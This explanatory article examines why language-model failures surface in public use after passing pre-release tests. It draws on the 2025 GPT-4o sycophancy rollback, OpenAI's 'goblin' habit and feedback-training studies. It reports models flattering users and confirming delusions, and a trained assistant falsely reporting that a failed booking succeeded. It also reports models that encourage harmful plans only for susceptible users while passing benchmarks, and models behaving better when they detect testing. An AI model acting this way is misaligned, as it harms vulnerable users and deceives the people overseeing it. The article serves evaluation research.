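# AI failures that appear in public use after passing tests before release

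## How a model is tested before release, and what changes when the public uses it

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, test each new version before release, and outside testers sometimes do too. Some models have passed these tests and then misbehaved in ordinary use in ways the tests did not show. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. Part of the explanation is what the tests measure and how they differ from public use.

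### The stages before release

OpenAI described its procedure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after that update went out. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests. For each update, engineers often try many small changes to the training separately and then combine them into one model. The combined model goes through four kinds of checks.

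The first is offline evaluation. Engineers run a fixed set of prompts through the model, without live users, and score the answers. OpenAI's sets covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the company used the scores as a proxy for how useful people would find the model. Code or a second model with marking instructions often does the scoring. A single pass is weak evidence even about one prompt, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore recommends several trials per task. Anthropic calculates that a system that succeeds 75% of the time will pass three trials in a row only about 42% of the time.

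The next step is spot checks, in which staff who know OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour spend long sessions talking to the model and judge whether its replies seem helpful and respectful. The sessions produce no score, but OpenAI values them because a person may notice something that the automatic tests and the user statistics miss.

OpenAI's safety evaluations had the clearest power to stop a launch. In May 2025 they dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help, and also with its answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (false statements presented as fact) and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to block launches. The most capable models face two further checks. Testers look for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as help with cyberattacks or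 biological weapons. Red teams, which are people or programs that deliberately try to make a model misbehave, look for weak points. A red team can adapt its approach to the model, unlike a fixed set of prompts, but its results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have and how many rounds they get. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, warn that a risk may not be low even if a red team fails to find it.

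The last stage is an A/B test, in which the company gives the new model to a small random share of users. It compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use with those of other users. These figures show whether people like the model, but they are a much weaker measure of whether it is good for them.

So in spring 2025 OpenAI could block a model for helping a criminal, but it had no formal rule for blocking one because of bad character. It promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for stopping a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to add a trial stage for volunteers in some cases. By June 2026 the company had added deployment simulation, in which it replays the openings of real past conversations to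 a new model and studies how the model continues them.

The public learns about this testing mainly from a model's system card. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, describes system cards as technical reports on how a developer built, evaluated and deployed a system. Most of the numbers in them come from offline evaluations. OpenAI (2026) notes in the card for its GPT-5.5 model that the results describe offline evaluations unless the text indicates otherwise.

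### The product around the model, and how often things go wrong

People usually use a model through a product that includes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer or the product's maker places before the user's messages. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps start every conversation with one that provides up-to-date information and encourages certain habits, such as discussing topics factually. The wording changes from time to time. The system prompt and the rest of the product code around the model, including its tools, memory of earlier chats, storage of text for reuse and default settings, are together called the harness. Anthropic points out that engineers testing an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, are testing the harness and the model together.

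According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), changing a system prompt is much quicker than retraining a model but has less effect, which is why the company went back to training to reduce sycophancy after first adjusting the prompt.

The same card reports both test scores and changes in prevalence, which is the share of responses or conversations in which a behaviour occurs. On an offline set of messages chosen because they might draw out flattery, the older GPT-4o model scored 0.145 and the new main GPT-5 model 0.052, a fall of about 64% (lower is better). In a random sample of real replies from early A/B tests, OpenAI found that the prevalence of sycophancy had fallen by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The two methods agreed well here, on a behaviour that OpenAI by then knew to look for. Neither result measures how often users received flattering replies, because the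 offline messages were deliberately awkward and OpenAI published only the relative change for the online sample.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) argue that most pre-release tests provide little evidence about how often a behaviour will occur in use, because testers pick prompts for their difficulty or severity. They propose defining prevalence by a fixed procedure in which the same grader, with the same instructions, labels one sample before release and another after it. A forecast made this way can be checked against the rate found after release and shown to be wrong, which is an advantage over a test score alone.

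### Four differences between a test and public use

The most obvious difference is that a model produces far more replies in public use than in testing. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. Suppose a model insults the user once in every 100,000 replies. If the chance of a behaviour in one reply is p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n replies is 1 − (1 − p)^n, so a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of catching the insult. At 2.5 billion replies a day, it would happen about 25,000 times a day. Much larger tests can still miss rare behaviours. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the lowest rate its replay method can detect at about one in 200,000 messages. A behaviour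 at that rate would occur 12,500 times a day at mid-2025 traffic.

The public also brings a wider range of people and purposes than any test writer imagines. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing make up nearly 80% of conversations, but these broad categories cover very different situations. If a new version is slightly readier to agree than the last, a student who asks whether her essay plan is sound might get a warm yes, which is fine. But a man who asks about lending his savings to a cousin might get the same warm yes, and so might a woman who has decided that her colleagues are plotting against her. Each of them sees only one pleasant reply, so the change is visible only to someone who can compare many conversations.

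Other faults stay hidden because only the user knows what he meant. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a person who gave ChatGPT an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The model didn't ask what he meant, and it wrote code that deleted entire rows without making a backup. The mistake became apparent only after he had run the macro and lost his data.

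Many tests consist of one prompt and one answer, while a real conversation can last an evening, and a model's behavior can shift gradually over that time. For example, a model might tell a couple planning a wedding at the third message that a band is beyond their budget, then fifty messages later, after much cheerful talk about the band, help them work out which bills can wait to pay for it. No single step would look like a reversal. Sheahan describes a small real case of the same type, in which ChatGPT ended almost every message over eight consecutive turns with the same offer of further help instead of doing the next thing. One such offer is harmless, but the repetition led the user to ask it to stop.

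Developers do test long conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that the company's offline tests for sensitive subjects typically use very long conversations whose earlier turns contain bad behaviour from past models. These tests measure whether the new model recovers from another model's mistakes, but they show little about how the conversation would have gone if the new model had written the earlier turns itself.

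Finally, the product around the model may differ from the one in the test, and the same model may then answer differently. Say an airline puts a model in its app and instructs it to answer in two sentences at most. A passenger asks whether 35 minutes is enough to change planes. In testing, the model would have added that she may have to change terminals and pass through security again. In the app, it just says yes.

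The system that testers examine can differ from the one the public uses. Anthropic publishes one version of the core system prompt for its current models, which applies to some chats with web search turned off; other chats run on unpublished versions. Updates to the prompt do not apply to the API, the interface through which other companies' programs call the model, so an outside researcher who tests Claude through the API tests it without the instructions that app users get. OpenAI offered a version of GPT-5 that uses more parallel computation on each question, but did not repeat its safety evaluations on that version because it judged the results for the ordinary one to be a strong proxy. That judgment may well have been right, but it was an assumption about a product that people were going to use.

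Each difference leads to its own kind of failure. The large number of samples produces rare but striking outputs, and the range of users produces changes that show only when many users' conversations are compared. Long conversations produce drift, a change in a model's behaviour as one conversation goes on. The surrounding product causes failures through the model's interactions with system prompts, tools and code. Real cases often combine these kinds. For example, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user, which is part of the product, sometimes made sycophancy worse.

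All four arise in ordinary use, when people want help and are not trying to break the model. Deliberate attacks are a separate problem with its own literature, which covers jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) and instructions that an attacker hides in a web page for the model to read. The tests that could block a launch in 2025 focused mostly on malicious users, so a model could do very well on them even though its behaviour towards everyone else was largely untested.

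### Why a failure goes unreported

A failure that reaches the public may have escaped for one of three reasons, and each calls for a different repair.

Some failures reach the public because no test looked for them. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it was still working out how to measure the model's replies to people in emotional distress. By November it had added such a test to its standard set. OpenAI reported that the August version of the everyday chat model kept within policy only 25% of the time on that test, against 94% for a version from October. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models were handling badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Even so, a test in August could have detected a problem that large. OpenAI also had no launch test for sycophancy when it released the flattering update, and the former head of its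 dangerous-capability testing concluded in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company had not run the right tests.

In other cases, a test checks for a problem but fails to detect it, sometimes because the test is too easy. OpenAI stopped relying on its older set of forbidden requests because recent models passed it almost perfectly, so the results no longer distinguished between them. A test may also measure the wrong thing. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory, but their benchmark scores hardly changed. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested, and may behave better as a result.

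A/B tests are also commonly limited by their size. For a behaviour that previously occurred in one reply in 10,000, a test that collects 50,000 replies from the new model should find about five cases if the rate is unchanged and about ten if it has doubled. But even at the unchanged rate, chance will produce eight or more cases about 13% of the time, so finding eight would be weak evidence of an increase. OpenAI acknowledges wide error bars in its A/B measurements for GPT-5.1. On mental health, the faster of the two GPT-5.1 models did slightly worse than its predecessor in offline tests and slightly better online, and the company had low confidence in the online result.

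The third possibility is that somebody saw a warning and the company released the model anyway. Before the April 2025 update, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the A/B results were good. More tests would not have helped, because the decision depended on how much weight to give an unquantified concern against good test results. OpenAI also released GPT-5.1 Instant with a known regression, which it disclosed in the system card. The model did somewhat worse than the previous version on emotional reliance, which means encouraging an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, both in offline tests and, with low confidence, in the A/B test.

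## Changes that show only when many users' conversations are compared

Some failures of language models can't be identified from a single reply. A model should encourage people sometimes and agree with them often, so someone who reads one encouraging reply has no reason to object. The failure is in how often the model encourages people, or whom it encourages. Similarly, a doctor may be right to prescribe antibiotics for a cough, but if she prescribes them for nine coughs in ten, something is wrong, even though each patient is satisfied and you couldn't tell from any single prescription. Detecting this kind of failure requires comparing many replies with a standard, such as the replies of an earlier version, the replies that other users get, or a set of cases with known right answers.

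Offline evaluations often mark each answer separately. If the answers are marked only for accuracy, safety and politeness, a model that has become slightly too agreeable can pass every item. Two cases at OpenAI, one harmful and one mostly comic, are unusually well documented.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in spring 2025, when about 500 million people used the product each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began to roll out a new version on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that one user asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. On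 Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The cause lay in reinforcement learning, the last part of the training. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI combines many signals, such as whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and the weight of each one affects the result. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes that the new signal and the other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

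The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. For example, suppose that under the old rewards a candid reply scores 10 points more than a flattering one, and that each of three changes cuts this lead by 4. After any one change the lead is 6, and after any two it is 2, so the model still learns to be candid. After all three, the flattering reply is ahead by 2, but engineers who tested the changes only singly or in pairs would have approved them all.

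OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that each change may have played a part. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who with their newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report more definitely that the teams who examined the update found that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. The main suspected cause is the same in both accounts, but OpenAI's did not include an experiment measuring how much each change contributed.

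OpenAI's engineers had made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Offline tests of behaviour also generally looked good, but none of the tests that decided a launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's rules for its models already discouraged it. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mainly on harm by malicious users, so they did not cover flattery. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Anthropic, by contrast, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

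Four employees told the reporters that users in the A/B test preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it each day.

The two accounts differ on what the hands-on testers noticed. OpenAI says sycophancy was not explicitly on the list of things to look for, and that some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate the user and keep the conversation going, and opened a discussion channel about sycophancy. If the reporters are right, the testers had identified the sycophancy before OpenAI overruled them.

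A later experiment helps explain why an A/B test would favour such a model. In the live study in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who received sycophantic replies rated reply quality 0.38 points higher than people who did not, and their stated likelihood of returning was 0.51 points higher. They also trusted the system more. But they became more convinced that they were in the right, by 1.06 points, and less willing to repair the relationship, by 0.51 points. An A/B test that counts ratings and return visits would record the higher ratings and likelihood of returning as improvements, and would miss the changes in conviction and willingness to repair the relationship.

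The rollback did not restore a neutral model either. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March whose gains in mathematics, science and coding it wanted to keep. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that the "last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. A developer that compares each version only with the one before can therefore approve a large change in small steps. If four updates in a row each make flattery 10% more common, the last model flatters people 46% more often than the original.

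### The goblin habit

The second case, which OpenAI explained in *Where the goblins came from* (2026), did little harm. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few of its answers asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody was very alarmed. A writer may compare a software bug to a goblin, and a user who saw one such comparison would probably have smiled.

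In early 2026, mentions of goblins and similar creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality, including "Nerdy", with a system prompt instructing the model to be an enthusiastic and playful mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, which is 26.7 times as many mentions per response as ChatGPT as a whole. The other 97.5% of responses contained 33.3% of the mentions, or 0.34 times the overall rate. Nerdy's rate was therefore about 78 times that of the other responses. OpenAI counted mentions, so a response that mentioned goblins three times counted three times, and people who chose Nerdy may also have asked different questions from everyone else. Neither effect is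 likely to explain a difference this large.

The playful system prompt partly explained the creature words. To look for a cause in the training, OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare outputs containing these words with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the outputs with creature words, so OpenAI had been rewarding mentions of goblins without knowing it.

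The company had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions of goblins also appeared in ordinary chats. One reason is that the same network produces every response, so training that changes its behavior in one setting can change it in others. OpenAI tracked how often the words came up during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. Suppose the rates begin at 78 mentions per 10,000 responses with the prompt and 1 without it, and both double. The change would be plain among Nerdy users, but hardly anyone else would notice a rise from 1 to 2 per 10,000, though it would apply to nearly all of the product's traffic.

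Reusing the model's own writing can then strengthen a habit. Developers often take a model's better outputs and train the model to imitate them in the next round (supervised fine-tuning). If some of these examples mention goblins, the next model becomes more likely to mention them, and its outputs may also become training examples. OpenAI found many creature words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Besides "goblin" and "gremlin", the model had picked up "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

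OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and the reasoning version of GPT-5.4 then mentioned the creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. That model mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, although OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI takes this as evidence that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. That is the most natural reading, but the company did not report training a second model without the reward to check.

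Employees who tested GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed its mentions of goblins at once, and OpenAI added an instruction telling the model to avoid them. The public then found the instruction. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the instruction, which forbids talking about creatures unless they are unambiguously relevant to the user's request. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* (2026) reports that some of the first people to notice the mentions of creatures had connected GPT-5.5 to OpenClaw, a tool that lets a model operate a computer, and found it calling software bugs gremlins.

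Mentions of goblins are much easier to count than flattery, because a computer can search for a word without anyone judging whether its use was excessive. OpenAI still found the rise only because a researcher suggested checking for the word. A developer could avoid relying on luck by giving the old and new models the same prompts and comparing how often each uses every word, but this would work only for faults that affect vocabulary.

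### How many responses a comparison needs

If a developer does know what to look for, the next difficulty is the size of the sample. Suppose that the old model does something undesirable in 0.10% of its responses and the new one in 0.15%. That is a rise of half, and a developer would want to know about it before release. The usual formula for the number of responses needed from each model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

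where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The figure 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, in a test that looks for a change in either direction. The figure 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The first term comes to about 7.85, the second to about 0.0025 and the square of the difference to 0.00000025, so n is about 78,000 responses from each model. In samples of that size the developer would expect 78 bad responses from the old model and 117 from the new one.

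With 5,000 responses from each model, the expected numbers are 5 and 7.5, and the test would detect the rise only about one time in ten. Smaller changes take many more responses to detect, because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates. Detecting a rise half as large, from 0.10% to 0.125%, would take about 282,000 responses from each model.

The figure of 78,000 also assumes, generously, that the developer is testing for a single behaviour. A developer who checks 20 behaviours at the 5% level would get one false alarm on average even if nothing had changed. Dividing the 5% among the 20 checks solves that problem but raises the requirement to about 149,000 responses per model.

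The formula also treats responses as independent, but a user prone to getting flattering replies will probably get several. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of responses per user and ρ measures how similar one user's responses are. With 20 responses per user and a ρ of only 0.05, the sample needs to be almost twice as large.

Grader mistakes also increase the number of responses needed to compare the two models. If a grader catches 90% of bad responses and wrongly flags one good response in 1,000, about half of its flags will be wrong when only one response in 1,000 is bad. It would then flag about 0.19% of one model's responses and 0.23% of the other's, and telling the models apart would take about 165,000 responses from each.

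After release, sample size is no longer a problem. At the mid-2025 level of 2.5 billion messages a day, a rise in bad responses from 0.10% to 0.15% would mean 1.25 million more every day, so an hour of traffic would be more than enough to detect the increase. But someone still has to choose which behaviour to look for and grade responses for it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in spring 2025 OpenAI's investigations team was searching ChatGPT for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company was not yet looking for signs of psychological distress.

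### Harm concentrated in a few users

An average can also hide a serious failure because the failure affects few people. The overall rate of a behaviour is the sum, over all groups of users, of each group's share of the traffic multiplied by the rate within that group:

overall rate = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₖrₖ

If a model encourages a dangerous plan in half of its conversations with 2% of users, and never does so with anyone else, the overall rate is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%. A model that did so in one of every hundred conversations with every user would have the same overall rate, although the first model is probably much more dangerous to the people affected because they encounter the behaviour repeatedly.

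OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best public estimates of how many users might belong to such a group. The company analysed ChatGPT traffic for signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal planning and unhealthy emotional attachment to the chatbot. It then compared an October 2025 update of GPT-5 with the August version on deliberately difficult offline tests and in actual use.

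| Sign | Users in a given week | Messages | Failures on the offline test, before → after | Estimated fall in failures in actual use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 73% → 8% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 23% → 9% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% → 3% | 80% |

With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. The shares of messages are several times smaller than the shares of users, so a random sample of messages will include these people even less often than their numbers suggest. OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change the figures substantially, and compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. The figures also count only people who showed signs in a given week. Mental health professionals told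 Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company may be understating the risk, because people prone to delusional thinking, perhaps 5% to 15% of the population, are the most vulnerable to constant validation.

A change that affects only a small share of messages is hard to detect in a random sample. If a model badly handles 10% of the 0.01% of messages with signs of psychosis or mania, and handles all other messages well, its overall failure rate under the mixture formula is 0.0001 × 0.10, or one in 100,000. If an update doubles the failures in this group, the overall rate rises to two in 100,000. By the sample-size formula, detecting that rise takes about 2.4 million randomly chosen responses from each model. Within the group, the rate rises from 10% to 20%, and about 200 responses from each model are enough to detect it.

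A developer would have to search about two million messages to collect those 200, but could then use them to test every new model. This is the strongest argument for offline tests made up of difficult cases. However, the size of an improvement on these tests may not carry over to ordinary use. Failures fell by 89% on the psychosis test but by an estimated 65% in real traffic. For emotional reliance, they fell by 94% on the test and 80% in real traffic. For suicide, they fell by 61% on the test and 65% in real traffic, although the second figure also reflects other safeguards that OpenAI introduced at the time. In all three cases, the tests correctly showed that failures had fallen.

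A developer can make these comparisons only if it knows which group to examine. OpenAI chose these categories after months of reports about users in distress. If a model treats some other group badly, such as people going through a divorce or people who write in a second language, its developer must think of that group before it can measure how often this happens.

### Measurements from 1.5 million Claude conversations

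*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and academic researchers, analysed 1.5 million conversations held on the consumer version of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could disempower users by leading them to false beliefs about reality, to value judgements that are not really their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. The researchers then read summaries of groups of similar conversations, which protected users' privacy.

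The most common severe problem was the potential to distort someone's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. It appeared in about 1,100 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.076%). A tester who read 1,000 of them at random would have a 47% chance of seeing no such case. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of this kind.

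In one group of the summarised conversations, Claude agreed over dozens of exchanges that users were the targets of organised surveillance, and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. Claude more often agreed with what users already believed than made things up. Some of these replies would look bad to anyone, but others would be hard to fault when read alone, because a person who asks whether a colleague's odd message was hostile may be right to suspect it.

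Rates varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of disempowerment, as did about 5% of those about society and culture and 5% of those about health. The rate for software development was below 1%, so although it made up about 40% of traffic, it contributed less than 0.4 percentage points to the overall rate. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle would contribute 0.4 points even if they made up only 5% of traffic. A test set that mirrors ordinary use would therefore draw about 40% of its conversations from software development, where the problem is rare.

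Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred. They found evidence in 0.048% of conversations that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% that a user had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message drafted by Claude that they later regretted. These figures are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets a message has little reason to return and tell the chatbot.

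The ratings are approximate. More than 95% of the model's labels were within one step of a human's, but on a four-step scale, a label that is one step off can mark a moderate case as severe. The first filter also missed about 10% of the relevant conversations. The researchers could not link conversations from the same user, so they could not tell whether the severe cases came from many people or from a few who returned often.

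Sharma and colleagues also studied changes over time, using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. An overall rate can rise because the model behaves worse within a group or because a high-risk group becomes a larger part of the traffic. For example, if the rate were 8% in conversations about relationships and 1% in all others, and relationship conversations grew from 5% to 10% of the total, the overall rate would rise from 1.35% to 1.7% without any change in the model. The researchers found that high-risk subjects had become more common, but the rates within them had also risen, so a change in subjects could not be the whole explanation. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and users may have become more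 willing to confide in Claude or to rate such conversations. The researchers did not attribute the rise to any single cause.

The same ratings are a real-world parallel to the April 2025 A/B test, because users approved of some conversations that harmed them. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was far below average when users had sent something they regretted, but still above average when they had adopted a distorted belief, presumably because those users did not know that anything had gone wrong.

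### What models learn from users' reactions

Sharma and colleagues also asked what would happen if a developer trained on such preferences. Developers commonly use a preference model, which learns to predict which replies people prefer and supplies the reward in training. The team wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each 32 times, and used a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to select among the answers. Stricter selection did not change the share of disempowering answers much, which suggests that the preference model, unlike the users, did not favour them but did not discourage them either.

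In earlier experiments, training directly on users' reactions gave much worse results. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small open models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. In each round, a second model played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained on the best- and worst-rated conversations. The four settings were a therapy chat, a booking assistant, advice about a risky choice, and political questions. Within a few rounds, the booking assistant learned to claim that a failed booking had gone through, because users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error. In the therapy chat, the simulated users wanted approval for violence, theft or drug use, and the model learned to give it.

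The researchers then made only some of the users in the therapy chat respond well to such approval. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from background details and encourage their harmful plans, while it gave everyone else sensible advice. This is the best strategy for getting good ratings, because encouraging everyone would have lost the approval of the other 98%. With 2% of users susceptible, the model scored the same on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. Mixing standard safety data into the training improved the benchmark scores but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy chat.

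The main weakness of this experiment is that it used simulated users whose vulnerability was easy to detect, because the background text implied that they were gullible or over-dependent on the therapist. The result held when the researchers removed that cue, but real people often reveal much less, and it was unclear what a model would learn if it could not tell who wanted approval.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested that case in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small open model, to be empathetic in conversation, using simulated users' emotional reactions as the reward. Some of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the model could not directly identify them. They varied the share of such users from none to half and kept the rest of the training the same. They then gave each trained model 1,000 posts from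 an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged half of the writers to be at fault.

Before training, the model told 34% of the at-fault writers that they were not in the wrong. Training without approval-seeking users left this figure almost unchanged, but it rose by three to four percentage points for every ten percentage points of such users in training. The model also reassured writers who had done nothing wrong more often, which was correct. A tester can't tell from a single reassuring reply that the model has become too lenient, and needs to compare its replies to several hundred posts with the forum's verdicts.

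Zhang and colleagues used signal-detection theory to test whether the model had become worse at recognising blame or more willing to reassure. H is the share of blameless writers whom the model reassures, F is the share of at-fault writers whom it reassures, and z converts a share into the matching point on a normal curve. The model's ability to tell the two groups apart is d′ = z(H) − z(F), and its strictness is c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2. The original model had an H of 61% and an F of 34%, so d′ was about 0.69 and c about 0.07. As the share of approval-seeking users rose from none to half, d′ rose slightly, by 0.12, and c fell by 0.46, so the model could still tell the groups apart as well as before but had become more willing to reassure both. Those changes correspond to reassuring about 79% of the blameless writers and 50% of the at-fault ones.

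Asking for honesty helped little. False reassurance rose by 11 points among at-fault writers who asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong, compared with 13 points among those who made no particular request. But when the researchers stated each user's wish during training, the result was close to what Williams and colleagues found in 2024. The model reassured at least 96% of the writers who wanted approval, whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter with the others.

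A model can learn little about a stranger from a short question, so training on average reactions is likely to make it more agreeable to everybody. The April 2025 update looks more like this, because the complaints came quickly and from ordinary users. A model that remembers earlier chats can learn far more about each user, so the targeted pattern becomes more plausible as memory improves. That pattern is also harder to detect, because an A/B test that averages over all users could miss it and outsiders do not have the conversations that would reveal it.

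Both experiments used small models and simulated users, so their exact numbers may not hold for ChatGPT or Claude. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether the amplification comes from the learned reward, the procedure that optimises the model against it, or the interaction of the two. Zhang and colleagues still found the effect when they changed the reward from the users' emotional reaction to a general quality rating by another model, although that rating tracked the users' reactions fairly closely.

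Standard tests again missed the change. On an established sycophancy benchmark, the trained Qwen models stayed within about four points of the original, but false reassurance on the forum posts rose by 6 to 25 points. Zhang and colleagues also examined empathetic models that other groups had published. Five of the six usable models gave more false reassurance than their base models to at-fault writers who had asked for honesty. However, the researchers had predicted the effect for two specific models, and only one of those clearly showed it. They recommend that developers report the mix of users they train on as they would report the reward.

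## Drift over long conversations

A long conversation is more likely than a short one to include a failure, even if the model doesn't get worse as the conversation goes on. If each reply has a constant 0.1% chance of some failure, the probability of at least one failure in 200 replies is 1 − (1 − 0.001)^200, or about 18%. Drift is a rise in the chance of failure per reply over the course of a conversation. If that chance rose steadily from 0.1% at the first reply to 1% at the 200th, the probability of at least one failure would be about 67%.

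If the rate of bad replies stays constant throughout a conversation, a developer can measure it on single replies and calculate the risk of a long conversation. If the model drifts and bad replies become more common, this calculation underestimates the risk, and the developer has to examine late replies directly. A tester who wants 50 examples of a 200th reply must generate 50 conversations, or 10,000 replies. Even then, if 1% of replies at that point are bad, there is about a 60% chance that the 50 examples include none.

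The two problems are also hard to separate in records of real use, because people who send 200 messages differ from people who send three. They may be lonely, absorbed in a theory, or stuck on a long piece of work. A difference between early and late replies therefore reflects both a change in the model and a change in who is talking to it. The cleanest test is to ask the same model the same question after conversation histories of different lengths.

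### Bing Chat in February 2023

After the first week of a limited preview of Bing Chat, the chatbot in its search engine, Microsoft reported that 71% of users had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs-up (*The new Bing & Edge*, 2023). It also found that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. Microsoft suggested that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. The company thought most people would never see this because it took a lot of prompting, though a few early users had held two-hour sessions.

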